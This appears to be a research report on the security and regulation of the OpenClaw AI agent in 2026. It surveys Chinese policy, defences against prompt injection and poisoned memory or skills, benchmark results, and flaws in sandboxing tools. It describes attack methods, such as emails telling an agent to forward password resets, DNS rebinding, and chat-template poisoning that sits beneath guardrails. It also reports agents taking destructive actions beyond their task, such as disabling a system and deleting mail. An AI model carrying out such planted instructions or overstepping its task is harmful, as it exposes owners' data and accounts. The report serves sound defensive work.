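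In the meantime, the central government had adopted a national policy on agents, the "implementation opinions" issued jointly on 8 May by the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the policy the first systematic treatment of agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. A commentary on the state-run news site Huanqiu said the policy was needed because wide use of OpenClaw had exposed new risks, including that someone could induce the agent to launch cyberattacks.

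The policy was meant to promote agents as well as control them. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks. The official also cited the government's target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents, new kinds of smart device and similar applications. The document describes 19 settings in which organisations could use agents. It guides officials and companies, but is not a law with penalties for running an agent carelessly.

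Several voluntary measures followed. In June China published its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which gives each agent a digital identity, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). This could help employers tell an agent's actions from an employee's. In July Baidu and other internet companies signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

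On 4 November CAICT and companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu published a broader convention. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that 20 organisations backed it and lists eight commitments, including commitments to improve security and protect users' rights. The signatories promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the article mentions no penalty for breaking the convention.

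Two days later the industry ministry issued a notice covering phones, tablets, wearable devices and similar equipment sold with an agent already installed. Manufacturers need a licence to connect such equipment to China's telecoms networks, and to get one they must now have the agent tested on the device. They must also assess the risk of fraud and report major changes, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code based on the national standards. 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that experts must assess a manufacturer's plans for updating devices already in use. App developers are also to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

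These requirements would apply to a phone maker that preinstalled an OpenClaw-like agent, but not to a person who downloads OpenClaw onto a laptop or an engineer who charges 500 yuan to install it.

A general AI law could eventually close this gap. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation. In mid-October, however, AI Safety in China was still covering drafts by legal experts rather than an adopted law.

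### Did private users have enforceable safeguards?

As Ryan said, Beijing's restrictions on OpenClaw itself did not cover ordinary users and private firms. He described these groups as having "no enforceable guardrails at all", but China already had cybersecurity and data laws, and how much they helped depended on who was running the agent.

The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law were all in force by February, according to Duan (2026) in *China AI Note*. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* explains that an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January, with more emphasis on AI and wider enforcement powers. More specific rules build on these laws. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) show that the rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content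 place most duties on the companies that provide these services.

People who used a company's hosted version therefore had some legal protection, so Ryan's "at all" is too strong for them. When Moonshot or MiniMax runs an agent on its own servers, it handles the customer's data, and the authorities can act against the company if it is careless with that data.

The authorities can also change what such companies offer. In April they issued binding rules on AI services that imitate people and form lasting emotional ties with users. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's best-known AI apps, announced that they would switch off the custom agents users had created, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). But the rules exclude workplace assistants, and OpenClaw was mainly a work tool.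 The government could have imposed enforceable limits on hosted agents of this kind, but chose to rely mostly on advice.

A private firm that ran OpenClaw on its own computers still had to protect its customers' data, and it remained responsible if an employee's agent sent a customer list to a stranger. This gave careful firms a reason to restrict agents, and TC260's guidelines later gave them a detailed model to follow. This duty was a weaker safeguard than the orders to state bodies, because the law did not require firms to keep OpenClaw off their laptops or run it in a sandbox, so a firm could ignore the danger until data leaked.

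Ryan's argument is strongest for individuals who installed the original program themselves. Data law might help if a company mishandled their information, but it could not make an agent ask before emptying its owner's inbox. The owner would also have trouble getting compensation. China's Supreme People's Court said in an opinion that the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A court in Hangzhou had already cleared a developer in 2025 over false output from its model, because the company had warned users and taken the usual measures to make the model reliable. Under the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court opinion, greater autonomy increases the provider's duty of care, which could help people harmed by agents. But the original OpenClaw has no Chinese provider to sue,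 unless the fault lay with the company that supplied the model.

The industry ministry issued its first warning in early February, and people were queuing for installations in March, so the dates do not quite support Ryan's claim that security warnings had "barely kept pace" with the craze. Enforceable limits came later than this advice and covered fewer people.

Alfred Wu, whom ASPI quotes from the South China Morning Post, found the mix of local enthusiasm and central caution predictable, since local governments pursue growth and the central government worries about data breaches. On this view, the subsidies and warnings were a normal division of labour rather than a breakdown in policy. The view has some merit, because a leak from a ministry or a bank could do far more damage than one from a start-up in Wuxi. It therefore made sense to restrict OpenClaw in government and finance first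 and let small companies find uses for it.

The central government was also promoting agents, so the division was less neat than Wu's description suggests. Its "AI+" policy encouraged the cities to spend money on agents, and the agencies that listed the dangers in May were also working towards 70% adoption. Even if the arrangement was normal, it protected only the organisations the central authorities chose to restrict. A retiree who had OpenClaw installed in Shenzhen was encouraged by a technology company and a city government, and was protected only by advice from the central agencies. By early December 2026 that advice had improved, but China still had no binding rule written for agents that people install on their own computers.

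## Safeguards and how well they work

People who install OpenClaw on their own computers have to rely mainly on technical safeguards. These can act on the model's instructions, the text it reads, its tool calls, the owner's approval of those calls, the machine and network, or the accounts the agent can use. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming OpenClaw* that a defence at any single point misses attacks that happen in several stages. For example, a false note might get past a filter on Monday and influence a payment on Friday.

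### Instructions to the model

The simplest safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions, such as "Never forward a password-reset email." The owner can write it in a minute, and it can cover cases that no programmer foresaw. But the model receives the instruction as text, along with the attacker's text, and may follow either.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, reports that stronger instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, though their effect on usefulness varied between models.

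Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their April tests of poisoned agents. With poisoned identity files, safety rules in AGENTS.md cut the attack success rate from 85.4% to 49.2%. GuardianClaw, a skill with a checklist for the model to go through before acting, cut it to 9.2%. With poisoned skills, attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time even with GuardianClaw, because harmful scripts ran without the model reading them. The checklist had little effect unless OpenClaw loaded it at the start of each session, since the agent did not open it on its own.

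Another instruction required the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. Averaged over four models, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes that went through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn. That may be too pessimistic, because an owner could still approve the legitimate changes. But the owner would have to distinguish them from the malicious ones, because the models could not.

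### Filters on incoming text

A filter checks an email before the model receives it, and either removes passages that look like planted instructions or withholds the whole message. It might well catch a sentence telling the agent to forward password resets, but it is less likely to catch a false statement.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences built by other researchers. The Amazon team wrote 90 cases in which an attacker tampers with the agent's current task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer's evidence might demand that amount, cite an invented policy that adds repair costs, or state that it is the authorised total.

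A filter from a defence called DRIFT cut the success rate of attacks that made plain demands from 15.0% to 2.4%. For attacks that made false statements about the current facts, the rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The filter reduced usefulness only slightly, and agents using it completed 98.0% of their tasks when there was no attack.

Filters interfere more with an agent's work when outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as a website's request to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one such helpful instruction in each of its 60 tasks. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, none with a filter called ProtectAI, and 10.0% with PIGuard, which some of the same researchers had built. An agent that handles mail will constantly receive instructions of this kind. For example, "Please return the signed form by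 Friday" comes from an outsider, but the owner wants the agent to deal with it.

### Rules that software enforces

A software rule takes effect after the model has chosen an action. For example, if the model tries to send a message to an unfamiliar address, a few lines of code can compare the address with a list of approved contacts and block the message. The code checks only the address, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can change the result of the check. The model could instead be instructed to write only to approved contacts, but the right wording in an email could lead it to ignore that instruction. The software rule loses this advantage if the agent can edit the list.

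Rules also miss harm that looks like normal work. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and stopped services until the system was inaccessible, although each step seemed justifiable on its own. In the refund case, the agent uses the right tool but enters the wrong amount. Progent, a defence that writes a policy for each task and checks tool calls against it, blocked less than 8% of the harmful calls that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

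A stricter defence, CaMeL, records where each value came from and lets only trusted sources set important values, such as a recipient or an amount. It stopped almost every attack, but agents using it could do little work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Zhang and colleagues | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded, Li and colleagues | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
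| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 15.6% | 98.7% | 27.6% | 55.0% |
| Repeating the user's request (Sandwich) | 10.4% | 98.5% | 31.2% | 63.3% |
| Filter, plan and checks on calls (DRIFT) | 7.0% | 88.9% | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Policy for each task (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Tracking the source of values (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

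The Amazon figures are averages over five models, while the AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o, a much older model. Progent looks nearly useless in the Amazon test and excellent in AgentDyn. One reason is that the AgentDyn attacks give the agent a new task, which often requires tools that a policy can forbid, whereas the Amazon attacks misuse tools that the original task needs. An agent that completes only 6.7% of its tasks also has fewer opportunities to do harm, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

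How much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness also depends on the task. DRIFT plans in advance, which suits predictable jobs, but nobody could fully plan the AgentDyn tasks before starting them. Some of the AgentDyn researchers had also built DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Zhang and colleagues wrote the CaMeL policies for their test, and CaMeL's developers might have got it to complete more tasks.

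Tests on OpenClaw itself gave more encouraging results, but the researchers were evaluating their own defences. Zhao and colleagues built a plugin with extra rules for sensitive resources such as wallet credentials, ran it on 123 ordinary tasks and concluded that it added little friction. They had written the rules for the same kinds of resources that their attacks targeted, so they knew what needed protection. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) also reports only a modest fall in completed tasks.

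### Human approval and approval fatigue

A person can stop a harmful action that breaks no rule, such as quoting a customer the wrong price. But this takes the person's time, and the agent may have to wait hours if the person is asleep.

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) built an approval layer for OpenClaw, described in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*. It lets known-safe commands through, compares the rest with 35 patterns of risky behaviour, judges their intent and asks a person about the most dangerous ones. In tests of six models on 47 attack scenarios, the layer raised the highest defence rate from 83% to about 92%. The lowest rose only from 17% to 19%, which is about one more scenario. A person cannot reject an attack that the layer never flags. The test involved no real approvers, so it could not measure how well people would decide.

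Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. For example, a hypothetical agent that checks mail every half hour and makes three requests each time would send its owner 144 requests a day. If one request in 5,000 were malicious, the owner would approve harmless ones for about five weeks, on average, before the first malicious one arrived. Even a conscientious person might stop paying attention in that time.

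Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how carefully OpenClaw's owners read approval requests, and the available evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so they instructed the agents to finish every task without asking. In April, OpenClaw's developers changed the default so that commands run without prompts. Both decisions suggest that frequent requests get in the way, which gives people a motive to approve them carelessly, but neither decision proves that people do so.

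Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. An owner who approves only outgoing replies, with the recipient and full text on screen, understands what they are approving, while one who has to approve a long shell command may have no idea what it does. OpenClaw also warns that its command approvals do not cover everything a program may load while running, and recommends isolation where an owner needs a strong boundary.

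### Isolation with NemoClaw and NanoClaw

Isolation limits the damage when the other defences fail. A hijacked agent on a separate machine cannot access the owner's photos or saved browser passwords, and network rules can stop it from contacting unknown servers.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts the agent's files, network connections and processes. Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that it can also connect the agent to a model on the owner's hardware, which keeps prompts away from outside companies. NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, runs agents in containers. A container is usually a weaker barrier than a virtual machine because it shares the core of the host's operating system. An agent inside a container can also read or damage any folder the owner has made available to it.

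Neither kind of isolation protects online accounts, as Summer Yue's deleted emails showed. Itach and Luz argue that the harm from a hijacked agent depends on the services it may use, not on the limits of its sandbox. Isolation also makes the agent less useful to people who wanted help with the files and programs on their main computer.

### Narrow and revocable credentials

Read-only access protects an email account from deletions because the mail provider enforces the limit on its own servers, where the agent cannot change it. The owner can also revoke the agent's token without changing their password. But anyone who steals a read-only token can read the whole mailbox, including password-reset emails.

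Some tools keep credentials away from the agent. Docker sells one that keeps the real key outside the agent's sandbox and adds it to requests as they leave. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* explains how an agent connecting a program to an online service may open a settings file just to find the key's name, which puts the key itself into the model's context. Docker cites a report by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code on GitHub leaks secrets at about twice the usual rate. This does not prove that the agents cause the leaks, since their users may differ from other programmers. Docker also has a commercial interest in the problem.

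### One mail agent in two set-ups

An owner who wants OpenClaw to sort mail and draft replies could install it on their everyday laptop with the default settings and give it full access to the mailbox. They could instead run it on a separate machine with a read-only mail token, let it connect only to a short list of services, and require approval before a reply goes out.

The owner's approval of outgoing mail is reliable only if the agent cannot send mail itself. The agent passes each draft to a separate program, which holds the credential for sending and shows the draft to the owner. The agent must also be unable to change that program or the network rules.

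| Attack | Default set-up | Restricted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to forward password resets and delete the originals | Works if the model complies | The agent cannot delete them, and the owner can refuse to send |
| A planted command uploads files to the attacker's server | Can take any file the owner can open | The network rules block the server, and the owner's files are elsewhere |
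| A malicious skill looks for passwords and keys | Can search the whole laptop | Can find the mail token, but needs a permitted route to send it out |
| An email contains a false price, which the agent repeats in a reply | The agent may send it | The owner has to notice the mistake |
| An email persuades the agent to rank a bank's warning as unimportant | Works if the model complies | Works if the model complies |
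| An email plants a false note in the agent's memory | Works if the model complies | Works if the model complies |

The restricted set-up still combines private data with untrusted content, two parts of the lethal trifecta, but the owner controls the main route for sending data out. This stops the most damaging attacks in the table even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Most of the remaining attacks rely on the owner not noticing something. A sender might ask the agent to "confirm the details on file", and the agent's draft reply might include a home address that the owner overlooks. The owner might also miss an urgent message because the agent left it out of the morning summary. A false note in the agent's memory could cause the same error every day until someone reads the file. An attacker may also be able to receive data through a permitted service, since a network rule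 that allows a chat service, for instance, does not necessarily limit whom the agent can message there.

The restrictions make the agent less convenient. With read-only access, it cannot move messages into folders or save drafts in the mailbox, so it can only sort emails by listing which to read first. It also cannot look up a train time for a reply unless the owner has allowed that website. But it can still read a hundred emails and draft answers to the ten that matter, which may be most of what this owner wanted.

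### The ClawKeeper tests

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several layers of protection in one package. It includes written security rules for the agent and a plugin that records activity, scans for dangerous settings and detects changes to important files. It also includes the Watcher, a second OpenClaw agent that monitors the first and can signal it to stop and ask the owner. Liu and colleagues rate the written rules as the weakest layer, because they depend on the model obeying them and an attacker could tell the agent to delete them.

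In March 2026 the package was tested on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and compared with seven other security tools for OpenClaw. All the tests used the Chinese model GLM-5. Two people judged whether each defence had stopped the threat without harming legitimate functions.

| Attack category | ClawKeeper | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% (ClawSec) |
| Leaks of credentials and private data | 85% | 70% (OSPG) |
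| Gaining unauthorised privileges | 85% | 60% (ClawBands) |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% (ClawBands) |
| Tampering with configuration files | 90% | 65% (SecureClaw) |
| Existing weaknesses in the set-up | 85% | 65% (ClawBands) |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% (Clawscan-Skills) |

ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks. None of the other tools covered more than three categories, so an owner would have had to combine several of them for similar coverage.

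The size of ClawKeeper's lead is less certain, because Liu and colleagues tested their own tool on attacks they had assembled. They published no result for unprotected OpenClaw, so it is unclear how many attacks GLM-5 would have refused anyway. With only 20 attacks per category, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The test also had no separate set of ordinary tasks, so it gives little idea of how often ClawKeeper would interrupt legitimate work.

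Running the Watcher on the owner's machine takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw. A hosted Watcher avoids this but receives information about the owner's sessions. An attacker who controls the first agent cannot simply uninstall the Watcher, because it runs separately. But the Watcher is also an agent that reads text from the session, so an attacker might be able to deceive it.

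### Flaws in the protective tools

On 25 August 2026, Itach and Luz disclosed a flaw in how NemoClaw connected OpenClaw to a local model. Ollama, the program that ran the model, normally accepts connections only from its own computer, so an agent isolated in a container could not reach it. NemoClaw therefore set Ollama to accept connections from every network the machine belonged to. Ollama has no password, and this setting also switched off one of its main checks against hostile websites.

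An attacker could use DNS rebinding to reach Ollama on the owner's computer when the owner visited the attacker's web page. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server. Once the page has loaded, the attacker changes the domain's record so that the name points to the visitor's computer. The browser identifies a site by its name, so it lets the page communicate with Ollama as if Ollama were part of the attacker's site.

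The researchers then added a hidden instruction to the model's chat template, which converts each conversation into the text the model processes. The instruction remained in later conversations, even though OpenClaw sent its own instructions each time. In Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw Lets a Single Web Page Hijack*, Luz said the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". OpenShell still limited what the poisoned agent could do to the computer, but not what it could do with the services it was allowed to use. An OpenClaw user with a cloud model and no sandbox would not have had this particular weakness.

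NVIDIA released a fix and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10, but the published version numbers conflict. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA listed version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading article, gives 0.0.35 as the fixed version for Mac and Linux and says the Windows version was still unpatched. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell that day. Two of the OpenShell flaws had a severity of 9.9, and one of them allowed an escape from the sandbox.

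Docker Sandboxes, which runs AI coding agents in virtual machines, had a flaw in the feature that keeps keys away from the agent. A developer can install a third-party "kit" that configures an agent, and approve the websites to which Docker may send a key. Docker recorded the approved websites but never checked the list afterwards, so a later version of the kit could substitute an attacker's server, and Docker would send the real key there without asking again. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the approval remained even after the sandbox was deleted, and that the key did not appear in the log.

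Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a dummy key. It had been in the product since 15 September, and Docker fixed it on 30 November. There were no reports of attacks using it. The list the developer approved was accurate at the time, so reading it carefully would not have protected them.

### Whether a safe agent is still worth having

Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary users can reduce the risks with simple, practical steps. They wrote a plain-language guide and a skill, Aegis4All, that checks an installation and helps the user repair it. Zhao and colleagues and *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* both report only small losses of usefulness, which supports the view that a protected agent remains usable. The mail example also supports this view, at least for an owner who is content to approve replies.

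Shea-Blymyer suggested in February that safe settings remove the reason to install OpenClaw. The AgentDyn results support him for open-ended tasks, where every defence that nearly eliminated the attacks also prevented much of the work. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the memory files that let an agent adapt to its owner also let an attacker change its behaviour.

Both views can be right because they concern different uses. An agent that drafts replies is nearly as useful when it has to wait for approval, but one that negotiates a purchase overnight would lose most of its value if it had to wait.

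Many owners would also struggle to put good advice into practice. Zheng and colleagues write that people without technical training may not know about a risk, may not know the remedy, or may be unable to apply it. The restricted mail agent needs a spare machine, a limited token, network rules and a separate program for sending. A person who had to pay someone to install OpenClaw would probably have to pay again for this setup.

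## The pace of adoption against the pace of repair

The March warnings compared how fast people were adopting OpenClaw with how fast its safeguards were improving. Krebs on Security wrote of "rapid adoption" and ASPI described a race, but neither measured the two speeds. Public figures allow a rough comparison. GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code, counts the people who have given the project a star, and the project publishes a security advisory when it announces a flaw and its fix.

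| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | Published advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Over 85,000 | No figure |
| Mid-February | 196,000 to 200,000 | 73 |
| 2 March | 247,000 | No figure |
| 30 April | No figure | 535 |
| 26 August | About 388,000 | No figure |

The January count comes from Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Willison (2026) recorded 196,000 stars on 15 February, and Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports 200,000 stars and 73 advisories at about the same time. The March figure comes from the project's own page, and the August figure from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Steinberger gave the April advisory count on the OpenClaw blog.

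OpenClaw gained about 6,500 stars a day between late January and mid-February, 3,400 a day over the next two weeks, and 800 a day from March to late August. This growth had therefore begun to slow before the March warnings appeared. From mid-February, the number of published advisories rose more than sevenfold by the end of April, while the number of stars had not quite doubled by late August. These figures are not enough to show that repair overtook adoption, because people can star a program without using it, and an advisory does not show that the program has become safer.

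### How many people use OpenClaw

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project with one click, to bookmark it or show approval, and the star stays even if they never install the program or delete it after a week. The count also excludes users who have no reason to visit GitHub, such as the retirees who queued for an installation in Shenzhen. Forks, copies of the code that developers make for their own use or to propose changes, take slightly more commitment. They rose from 11,500 in late January to 81,000 in August, but a developer can copy the code without running an agent.

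Direct claims about users are no more reliable. Fort wrote in February that "millions of people" were running OpenClaw, but gave no source and referred elsewhere in the same article to tens of thousands of deployments. The lower figure is closer to what internet scans found. In July the foundation announced on the OpenClaw blog that 4.5 million new claws were "being born every week", without defining a claw. If each were a new user, the program would have gained 18 million users in four weeks. The figure may include temporary agents that a company starts for a single job, or fresh copies that automated tests install. In the same announcement, the foundation reported that nearly 30,000 people had signed up for the 34 meetings that enthusiasts held in 16 countries over five months, a figure that is easier to interpret.

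OpenClaw is free, so there are no sales figures, and nobody seems to have published a count of weekly users. At the end of August, the technology news site TechSpot thought that most people had moved on to similar agents inside apps they already paid for, and that those who stayed used OpenClaw for narrow jobs, such as watching an inbox or comparing flights. TechSpot based this on forum discussions, which are weak evidence, but it is compatible with the star count. People seldom remove a star, so the total can keep rising while the number of active users falls.

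### Why advisories rise

Steinberger reported that OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The project published 535 of them as advisories and rejected 746 as invalid. Reports submitted as critical had the lowest publication rate, with only 14 of 109 published. He gave examples of rejected reports, such as a complaint that people could run commands through an agent designed to run them. Those examples deserved rejection, but outsiders cannot check the other rejections because GitHub keeps such reports private unless a project publishes them. The advisories also leave out most prompt injection, which the project does not normally count as a flaw.

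A rise in the number of flaws found can mean that the code contains more of them, that people are looking harder, or both.

OpenClaw certainly came under more scrutiny. An AI system from AISLE, a company Fort co-founded that sells automated flaw-finding, found 15 of the first 73 published flaws in a couple of weeks. Automated searching of this kind also produces false reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January because plausible but worthless ones had overwhelmed them. Researchers also gain a reputation from finding flaws in a famous project. Vincent Koc, who was credited with nine of the first 73, told GitHub that he turned to security because Steinberger had been ignoring him. Koc is now the foundation's chief architect.

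But scrutiny only reveals flaws that already exist. Most of AISLE's findings were failures to check whether a caller had permission to reach the agent, similar to those that Suwansathit and colleagues found in the chat adapters. In the worst case, OpenClaw's telephone extension accepted callers with no number. The code was also growing quickly, and new code usually brings new flaws. The number of recorded changes rose from 10,000 in mid-February to more than 80,000 in late August. OpenClaw's advisories therefore probably rose because of both closer scrutiny and new flaws.

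Determining whether a rise in reports came from new flaws or more searching would take repeated searches with the same effort, or a record of when each flaw entered the code. Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly as the project hardened its software. The hardening may explain the drop, but the project had also published a document explaining which reports it would reject, and some researchers may have lost interest.

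A professional audit gives somewhat better evidence because auditors look for flaws systematically. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account in September, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low, with none critical. In February, AISLE had rated ten of its 15 findings high or critical. The difference is encouraging, though the two companies searched in different ways and may have scored severity differently.

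Several of the flaws Trail of Bits found arose when an agent did a job in many steps. OpenClaw might check a permission at the start and then act on something slightly different, or fail to pass a restriction on to later steps. A person whose access to an agent had been revoked could also keep that access during a job already running. The project fixed what ClawBeat calls "all actionable issues" in version 2.0 and in a long-term version for users who want fewer changes. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security engineers check findings before passing them to a project's maintainers. OpenAI employs Steinberger and donates to the foundation, so it has an interest in a good result, although Trail of Bits is a separate company.

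### More people to fix it

Jamieson O'Reilly, who had drawn attention to OpenClaw's open control panels in January, was helping the project within weeks. The blogger jcmunera described OpenClaw as a disaster on 31 January, but sixteen days later jcmunera's *OpenClaw Security Evolution* reported that it had fixed more than 40 flaws and recruited "a serious security advisor". When Krebs on Security quoted O'Reilly in March, he was both one of OpenClaw's best-known critics and part of the effort to repair it. No public record seems to credit particular fixes to his appointment, so its effect is hard to judge.

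Steinberger used to make every release alone. By the time of his post, a second person helped, and automated tests ran an agent through complete tasks before the maintainers accepted a change. Tencent had assigned full-time maintainers to security and ClawHub, and NVIDIA had contributed engineers. But staffing lagged well behind adoption. The foundation introduced its first paid staff in July, about five months after OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars, and six of the ten worked in engineering.

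### OpenClaw 2.0

The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. Its announcement on the OpenClaw blog says the update contained over 16,000 proposed code changes, about half of all those the project had ever accepted. Most of the post is about easier installation and a rebuilt browser app. It lists security among the areas that changed but does not describe the security changes.

TechSpot describes several safeguards in OpenClaw. When the agent needs a password or key, OpenClaw now masks the request so that the secret never enters the chat history or the model's context, and an email cannot trick the model into repeating it. OpenClaw also shows where a plugin came from before the user installs it, which helps someone who recognises a suspicious publisher but does not tell them whether the code is safe. Owners can restrict the agent's file access to its workspace. Their approval of an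 automated job expires if the job's behaviour changes, so an attacker who alters the job cannot rely on the earlier approval.

The Register, a British technology news site, objected that the sandbox was still off by default, that OpenClaw did not encrypt secrets stored on disk, and that the new shared sessions lacked network-level and file-system-level limits. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to start using but did not make it secure by default.

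Masking hides a key from the model, while encryption protects the file that holds it from malware or another user of the computer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had already criticised OpenClaw for keeping keys in unencrypted files and recommended the operating system's own password store. Encryption would not protect keys completely, because an agent that works overnight must be able to use them while its owner is asleep, but it could stop a thief who copies the file. Without a sandbox, a malicious skill's script may also be able to open the file directly.

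Steinberger had defended the project in his earlier post, writing that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default, and that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. He thought ordinary users had already lost features because of protections against threats that arise only when several people share an agent. Maintainers told GitHub that tighter workspace limits brought complaints, while looser ones could lead to security incidents.

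This defence suits version 2.0 less well than it suited earlier versions. The largest addition was shared sessions, so the project was now encouraging several people to use one agent. It had also moved most of the configuration out of the initial set-up, so newcomers can start talking to an agent before they have thought about its permissions. People attracted by an easier installation are the least likely to turn on a sandbox themselves. OpenClaw's documentation calls the sandbox imperfect but says it "materially limits" access to files and processes when the model does something dumb. The Register's criticism of the defaults is therefore sound, even though many of the repairs were real.

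### From discovery to patch

Developers need time to fix a flaw and owners need time to install the fix. Safer default settings and binding rules can take longer still. OpenClaw's developers did best at fixing reported flaws, the part they controlled most directly. They fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours and released a fix for CVE-2026-25253 before its discoverers announced the flaw. All 15 flaws that AISLE disclosed in February had fixes by the time Fort wrote about them, though AISLE had reported others that were still open.

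These cases may be unusually fast, because security companies publicise flaws that a project has just fixed. The size of the queue gives a broader picture. Subtracting the published and rejected reports from Steinberger's total leaves 28, presumably still open. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number waiting divided by the number arriving each day. At the average rate of 12 new reports a day, the average wait for a decision would have been between two and three days. Fewer reports were arriving by then, however, which would make the wait longer. A few difficult flaws could also have stayed open for months without changing the average much.

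OpenClaw released 106 versions in its first 230 days, roughly one every two days. It then released nothing for nearly seven weeks while it prepared version 2.0. If developers finished a repair during that pause, most users may not have received it until version 2.0 came out.

### From patch to installation

There is very little evidence on how quickly owners installed these fixes. No one seems to have published the share of installations running each version over time. Internet scans could measure this only for exposed control panels.

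Frequent releases gave owners a reason to postpone updates. Someone who wanted every fix had to update about three times a week, and updates sometimes broke the agent. The OpenClaw blog lists a post titled *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week* about two releases in late April, and TechSpot found users complaining in July that the gateway would not start after an update. Version 2.0 changed how OpenClaw stores conversations, which made it hard to go back to an older version, and the project recommended a backup before upgrading. An owner whose agent works well may reasonably postpone an update like that, but doing so also delays its security fixes.

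Many of the flaws also had no number in the public CVE catalogue. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, explain that companies' update-tracking software often relies on these numbers. A flaw without one may not appear in a security team's reports. The backlog could therefore keep a company from learning that it needed a fix, though it did not stop OpenClaw from making one.

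BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw* shows the size of the backlog in February. It lists 67 flaws that Germany's federal cybersecurity office had catalogued, most of them fixed in version 2026.2.14. Only 15 had a CVE number. None of the five critical flaws had one, so a company that searched only for CVE numbers would have missed them all. One of the five, rated 9.9, let someone with access to the gateway run commands on connected computers without approval.

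Some owners could not be sure which version they needed. Ristig and Hill write that OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked in version 2026.2.26, while TechRadar advised its readers to install 2026.2.25 or later. According to SecurityWeek, Alex Polyakov, founder of the security firm Adversa AI, had given up hope that more advisories and warnings would solve such problems. He released SecureClaw, a free tool that runs 55 checks on an individual installation. It can help owners who know about it, but it does not measure how many others are still running old versions.

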